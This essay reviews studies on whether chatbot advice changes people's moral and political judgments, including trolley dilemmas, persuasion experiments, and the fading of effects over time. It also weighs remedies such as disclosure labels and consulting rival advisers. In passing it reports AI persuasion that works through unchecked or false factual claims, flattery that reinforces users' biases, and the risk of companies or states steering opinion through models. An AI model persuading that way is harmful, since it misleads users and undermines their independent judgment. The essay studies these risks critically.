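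Even if explanations increase influence, people may not be weighing them. One participant said the AI probably had all the moral norms uploaded into it, and another agreed that it knew more about morality than he or she did. For these two, the explanations seem to have served as evidence of the AI's expertise. A third had taken in a reason the AI gave, recalling its point that everyone in the dilemma had been in the same position, so it could be right to save the five. The experiment does not distinguish between these two kinds of response.

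### What a group without advice reveals

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, reports four studies. The first had 1,168 participants, mostly students, and included a group that received no advice, which the other experiments lacked. The remaining participants read nine dilemmas, ranging from choosing between a train and a bus to deciding who should die, with short, explained recommendations that they believed came from an AI or a human expert.

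Advice to follow a moral rule made people more likely to follow it, but utilitarian advice had little effect. This counts against the idea that people accept whatever a machine recommends. It also seems to conflict with the bridge experiments, where about three-quarters of people advised to push approved of pushing, which most people normally reject. But the dilemmas, countries and wording all differed, and Krügel and colleagues had chosen the bridge case because advice had strongly affected people's judgments about it before. Ikeda likewise found that ChatGPT's advice didn't influence every decision, and that decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant.

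Wolff's participants found the hardest dilemmas somewhat easier when they had advice, which would fit the idea that advice offers an escape from agonizing decisions. In less severe cases, they felt somewhat less responsible for their choices. But the advice also changed decisions in the easier dilemmas, so relief from agony can't fully explain its influence.

The second study used twenty everyday dilemmas and found that both altruistic and selfish advice influenced people. In the third study, participants heard from an AI and a human at once. When the two agreed, people mostly followed their advice. When they disagreed, people showed no general preference for the human or the AI, and chose according to what the advice was and how helpful they found it. This is roughly what we would expect if people were judging the advice rather than the adviser, but also if they were picking the advice they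 already liked.

In the fourth study, people made a decision and then received advice. They were much less likely to stick to their decision if the advice opposed it, particularly in everyday dilemmas and when they had first chosen the utilitarian option in a life-and-death case. Those who found the advice helpful were more likely to change their minds. Wolff thinks people use advice to save effort, which is plausible, but the helpfulness ratings don't establish it, because people who have just changed their minds have a motive to call the advice helpful.

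### Disliking the adviser and following the advice

People say they don't want moral guidance from machines. Landes and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Bigman and Gray, which found that people are averse to machines making moral decisions, and more recent work in which people trusted a human adviser more than an AI that gave the same advice. Participants in the laptop studies had the same attitude. In the third study, most reported that the AI hadn't affected their answer, and they tended to reject the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change. Those who read good reasons reported more rethinking than those who read only the recommendation, although the two groups' answers moved by similar amounts.

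None of the experiments that compared the same advice under a human and an AI label, including Wolff's four studies, found a reliable difference in its influence. Surveys of how much people trust AI on moral questions are therefore a poor guide to how much its advice will influence them.

A dislike of machine advice could still protect people at an earlier stage, because outside an experiment they can choose not to ask for it. The researchers gave advice to everyone, including people who would never have asked a chatbot about their uncle. Landes and colleagues expect that artificial moral advisers may struggle to attract users for this reason. But someone who asks a chatbot only how to word an online advert for her laptop may also get a remark about her promise to her uncle, and she will have read it before she can decline it.

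The influence was also limited. In the third study, the average answer was still on the altruistic side of the scale, even after participants received good reasons to be selfish or a recommendation to be selfish without reasons. A person who moves a slider towards selling the laptop online may think only that this promise matters a little less than she first supposed, without changing her view of promises in general.

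### Which route the advice took

A machine's output could change a moral belief by supplying considerations, by leading a person to trust its verdict, or in some other way. These experiments had little chance of detecting the first route because participants already had the relevant facts. Laptop sellers know that $300 is more than $200, and people reading a trolley case know how many lives are at stake. We can therefore learn very little from the results about someone like the shrimp eater, who changed her mind after learning something new about shrimp.

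The laptop and bridge experiments are more informative about verdicts. In both, people's answers moved towards a recommendation that came with no reasons. Landes and colleagues call this deference. If that is right, the philosophical objections to taking moral beliefs on trust would apply to much of what chatbots already do.

But deference normally involves some trust in the source, and that trust should depend on evidence of reliability. Participants gave AdviceAI about the same weight whether its earlier answers had been useful or ridiculous. Some may have thought this particular answer looked sound regardless of the earlier ones. For others, the recommendation may have acted more like a nudge, by making one option more prominent, giving them permission to choose it, or hinting at what the researchers hoped to see. Such a nudge would belong to the third route, and the experiments can't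 separate it from trust.

The systems used also limit what these studies can show. The newest model the researchers name is the GPT-4o of August 2024, and the bridge experiments used answers from the first weeks of ChatGPT. In the laptop studies, GPT-4o wrote its moral advice in advance, so participants could not question it or object. A current model could tailor its reasons to the person and answer her objections, which would give the reasons a better chance of influencing her judgment. Repeated conversations could also have effects that one short text cannot.

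A better test would use a question on which the AI has something new to tell people, such as whether it is wrong to eat farmed shrimp. Researchers would ask everyone for a judgement, then give one group the evidence that shrimp feel pain, a second only the verdict "wrong", a third both, and a fourth a text about something else. The difference between the first and third groups would show how much the verdict adds once people have the evidence. A week later, they could tell some participants that the evidence was unsound and others that the system gives half its users the opposite answer, and record who returns to their old view. At the end, they would have to tell participants which of these claims were true.

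## The effects of repeated and widespread use

The laptop and bridge experiments measured how one short text affected one answer. Someone who consults a chatbot every week for years might change more deeply and come to weigh rules, consequences and other people differently, even on questions she never asked it.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as a rule against deliberately sacrificing someone, and the other argued for whatever would produce the most well-being overall.

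### Twenty dilemmas with the same adviser

In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same 20 with one of the chatbots and judged each again after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 again without a chatbot.

A single dilemma can't show why someone refuses to harm one person to save five. She may care about the rule, or she may care little about the five. The researchers therefore used a method called *process dissociation*. In half of the dilemmas, the harm does more good than bad. In the other half it achieves too little to be worth it, so both rules and outcomes count against it. Someone who cares about outcomes will treat the two halves differently, while someone who cares only about the rule will reject the harm in both. The method gives each person a score for outcomes (U) and a score for rules (D):

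U = P(reject harm | not worth it) − P(reject harm | worth it)

D = P(reject harm | worth it) / (1 − U)

A person who rejects nine of the ten pointless harms and five of the ten useful ones has a U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a D of 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83. The published averages are on a different scale, on which one unit is roughly the typical spread between people:

| Chatbot and leaning | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
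| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based chatbot: leaning towards rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based chatbot: leaning towards outcomes | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based chatbot: leaning towards rules | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based chatbot: leaning towards outcomes | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued from by about 0.8 units and had no reliable effect on the other leaning. Roughly three-quarters of the shift remained after two weeks.

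Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments. They may have, but participants answered the same 20 dilemmas every time, so someone who had talked a case through and decided that the harm was acceptable might simply have remembered that decision two weeks later. The discussions were also short, at about two and a half exchanges per dilemma, and all took place in one stage of the study. This is more repetition than a single recommendation about a laptop, but far less than years of use.

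The second experiment tested for effects on new questions. It had 274 American participants, including a control group who judged the dilemmas alone. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, ranging from freedom of choice on abortion to compulsory organ donation and the torture of terrorists.

Lyu and colleagues estimated how much each chatbot changed a moral leaning and how closely that leaning went with support for each policy. Multiplying the two gives the chatbot's indirect effect. The rule-based chatbot had a negative indirect effect on agreement with ten of the 11 policies and on willingness to vote for each of the 11. The largest drop, for abortion, was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The outcome-based chatbot had no detectable indirect effect on any policy. The researchers suggest that people who lean towards rules avoid endorsing changes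 that might violate a value, whereas people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy would lead to.

The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, but they couldn't assign participants' leanings, so the link between those leanings and views on policies is only a correlation. Someone who answers "no" to all 20 dilemmas gets the highest possible rule score, and a person in the habit of saying no may also reject new policies. That habit could explain the link, since it is hard to name a moral rule that counts against abortion rights, gun restrictions and torture all at once. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot with a consistent moral position can change people's answers to dilemmas, but weaker evidence that it can change their political views.

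### How long a changed view lasts

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, also found changes in moral judgments after two weeks. They recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. The ratings it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Those it tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. The chatbot had a small and inconsistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the offenders.

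The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer twice. The comparison ratings, for acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot, averaged 5.4, so they were unlikely to show this drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. However, the results for strictness came from only 26 people, so somebody should repeat the study with a larger sample.

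A much larger project suggests that most of the influence fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier LLMs with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. Participants rated a UK policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without knowing which, and rated it again. The debaters moved opinion by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the AIs by nearly 14. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

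AI also influenced how much money people gave. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers from a firm that had once raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21p.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Among those who rated their policy a second time, typically ten months after the conversation, the AIs' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

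A single conversation about a policy therefore has little lasting effect, so the long-term effect depends largely on what happens when people have many. If opinions drift back at a steady rate, a drop from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months means that about 83% of the effect remains from one month to the next. If a monthly conversation only restored the original effect, a person's view would stay 11 to 13 points from where it started. If the conversations added up in full, the total would climb towards 74 points. That is surely too high, because an adviser would run out of new arguments and opinions can shift only so far. The true figure could be almost anywhere in between, or lower if people grow tired of the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

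### What carries over from conspiracy theories

There is better evidence from outside ethics that changes in belief can last. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. Belief fell by around 20% and did not change significantly over the next two months. A September 2026 update to the study's public data, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, corrected the number of believers in the main analyses to 2,044, and both results still held.

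In *Just the Facts*, the same researchers (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) later removed possible causes of the effect one at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people. The conversations worked about as well when the AI wrote half as much, when it sent one tailored message instead of having a dialogue, and when participants knew that it would try to change their minds. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. The effect also does not seem to depend on deference to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that it occurs even when people think they are talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that chatbots succeed even though people know they are AI.

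These results carry over best to the factual side of a moral belief, such as the shrimp eater's old assumption that shrimp can't feel pain. They are much weaker evidence about values, since a study of crustacean nerves can't refute someone who accepts that shrimp suffer but thinks it doesn't matter. The persistence of the effects may not carry over either. The evidence against most conspiracy theories is one-sided, so a person who has heard it is unlikely to meet an equally good reply later, whereas she probably will on a contested moral question. That might also help to explain why changes in opinions about policy faded, although testing after two months is very different from testing after ten.

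Persuading people with factual claims doesn't always move them towards the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion was more closely related to the number of checkable claims in a conversation than to the number of accurate ones. The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). So even people who judge every consideration for themselves may be using false information.

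### When millions ask the same few systems

In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill points out that a handful of AI companies decide the character of systems that millions of people ask for advice. Wiblin adds that a handful of people inside those companies may make the decision. A small push on millions of users in the same direction could then matter more than a large push on one person. Critics worry about at least five consequences of widespread deference to AI.

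People who judge less may become worse at judging, since the abilities Hills describes come with practice. A woman who asks an LLM about every white lie and every quarrel with her sister gets less practice. She then finds it harder to spot a bad answer, accepts more of them, trusts herself less and asks more often. Richter warns of this atrophy. He adds that critical judgement develops against the resistance that good friends and teachers provide, which a flattering chatbot doesn't offer.

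This is an argument rather than a measurement. Lyu and colleagues had people judge alone after using a chatbot, but the scores measured which way people leaned, not how well they reasoned. The end of the spiral needs less proof than the beginning, because participants in the laptop study gave full weight to an adviser that had recommended potted plants, even though they hadn't spent years neglecting their judgement.

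Many users of the same system may also make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 101 people vote on whether to ban shrimp farming, each judges correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time, because at least 51 people would have to be wrong at once for it to be wrong. If everyone instead follows an adviser that is right 90% of the time, each voter is right more often, but the majority is now right only 90% of the time, because it is wrong whenever the adviser is.

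The tests on non-moral questions support part of this, since even models from different companies often chose the same wrong answer. But those tests didn't measure whether users' moral views converge. Flattery could have the opposite effect. MacAskill worries about systems that reinforce people's existing political biases and ethical views, and a system that agrees with both a hunter and a vegan will not bring their views closer together.

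If views do converge, the agreement will look like evidence that the shared view is right. The shrimp eater asks four friends whether her dinner is wrong, and all four think it is. She becomes much more confident, unaware that three of them asked the same chatbot. The same thing could happen in an opinion poll, or when a new model is trained on text that older models wrote. Finding out how often people mistake copied opinions for independent ones would take empirical research.

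Hidden moral assumptions could spread the same way, and the experimental evidence is strongest for this effect. The chatbots in Lyu and colleagues' study passed on their leaning by discussing cases, without campaigning for any policy. The influence may also be hard to notice. Teng and colleagues' participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, although this is only indirect evidence that they didn't realise what it was doing.

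But the researchers deliberately gave those chatbots their moral positions. Ordinary LLMs are less consistent, as their changing rankings of wrongs showed, and an inconsistent model doesn't push all its users in the same direction. The danger is greater if someone chooses the model's positions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that companies could tilt public disputes by deciding which positions their models will argue for, and Richter fears that states could use such systems to steer opinion.

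Finally, moral dissent could become rarer. In 1738 the Quakers of Philadelphia expelled Benjamin Lay, who had denounced the slave owners among them. In 1776 they forbade their members to own slaves. If Lay had first consulted an adviser that reflected the respectable opinion of his day, it might have persuaded him to drop his protest or make it more politely. A plausible reply is that a lonely dissenter can talk through an unpopular view with an LLM and use it to find the best case for that view. Enoch wants to use AI for much the same purpose.

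### Shared errors and older authorities

The adviser compared poorly in the shrimp farming vote because the voters' mistakes were independent. Real people grow up with the same customs, so most of them may share a mistake. If 70 of the 101 voters have learned from childhood that animals don't matter, and they are wrong, the majority will be wrong every time until something outside their upbringing corrects them. An adviser that is right 90% of the time would then be a great improvement.

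*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports that 93% of its American respondents held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that a government budget works like a household's. After three rounds of conversation with GPT-4.1, agreement with the belief under discussion fell by an average of 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Ethics has no comparable consensus, but many moral disputes depend on facts, and a widely used AI adviser could correct many people's mistaken beliefs about those facts.

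Books, clergy and newspapers have shaped moral views for centuries. A villager with one priest and one holy book probably heard fewer moral opinions than someone who uses three chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the effect of AI persuasion depends on what it replaces, since much political advocacy is already selective or misleading. They also doubt that persuasiveness matters as much as reach. Their participants were paid to discuss a policy for about 14 minutes, which few people choose to do in their free time.

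A chatbot still differs from a preacher because its advice is private, whereas a congregation can argue about a sermon afterwards and a rival can answer it. A chatbot also replies to the listener's own objections as she raises them, and it can supply far more material. In the debating experiments, the LLMs answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the human debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the LLMs to human speed and length, the LLMs did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

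### Testing the remedies

One proposal is to tell users which way a model leans. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a political version of this by warning some respondents, before the conversation, that ChatGPT's training favoured sources on the other party's side. The strongest warning, which included a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party, reduced the change in belief by 28%.

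The warning also had a drawback. In this experiment the AI was defending the economists' consensus, so the people who resisted it kept beliefs that experts think are false. They wrote and argued more, but disclosure did not make them better at telling good arguments from bad. Other kinds of disclosure have had less effect. Conspiracy believers who knew that the AI meant to persuade them changed their minds about as much as those who didn't know, and Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased writing assistants shifted attitudes even after an explicit warning.

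A label such as "this model tends to favour the greatest overall good" might work differently. Few people identify with a moral theory as they do with a party, so many users might ignore the label. But Lyu and colleagues cite work by Myers and Everett showing that people distrust utilitarian advisers, so the label could cause some people to reject a utilitarian argument without reading it.

Another proposal is for the system to ask for the user's view before answering, or instead of answering, as in the Socratic designs. Asking first doesn't seem to offer much protection by itself. Lyu and colleagues' participants had judged every dilemma alone a week before they used the chatbot, the laptop sellers had already moved the slider once, and the conspiracy believers had written out their evidence. All three groups still changed their answers. Asking first could be worthwhile if it keeps people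 in practice at judging for themselves, but these experiments didn't measure that.

MacAskill would like an AI somewhere between an obedient tool and a preacher, one that helps people reflect on their values without announcing that Kantianism is true. This would avoid the most obvious way to impose a moral theory on millions of users, but the company would still decide what counts as helping someone reflect, including which objections the system raises and when it stops raising them.

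The remaining proposal is to consult several advisers that disagree. The rule-based and outcome-based chatbots each shifted their users' views by about the same amount, so a person who talked to both might end up close to her original view after hearing the case for each side. The advisers would have to differ in substance, and models from rival companies may not. Someone would also have to make sure she heard the second adviser, because people who like the first answer have little reason to ask again. Even then, she might pick the answer she wanted, as Wolff's participants may have done when an AI and a human disagreed.
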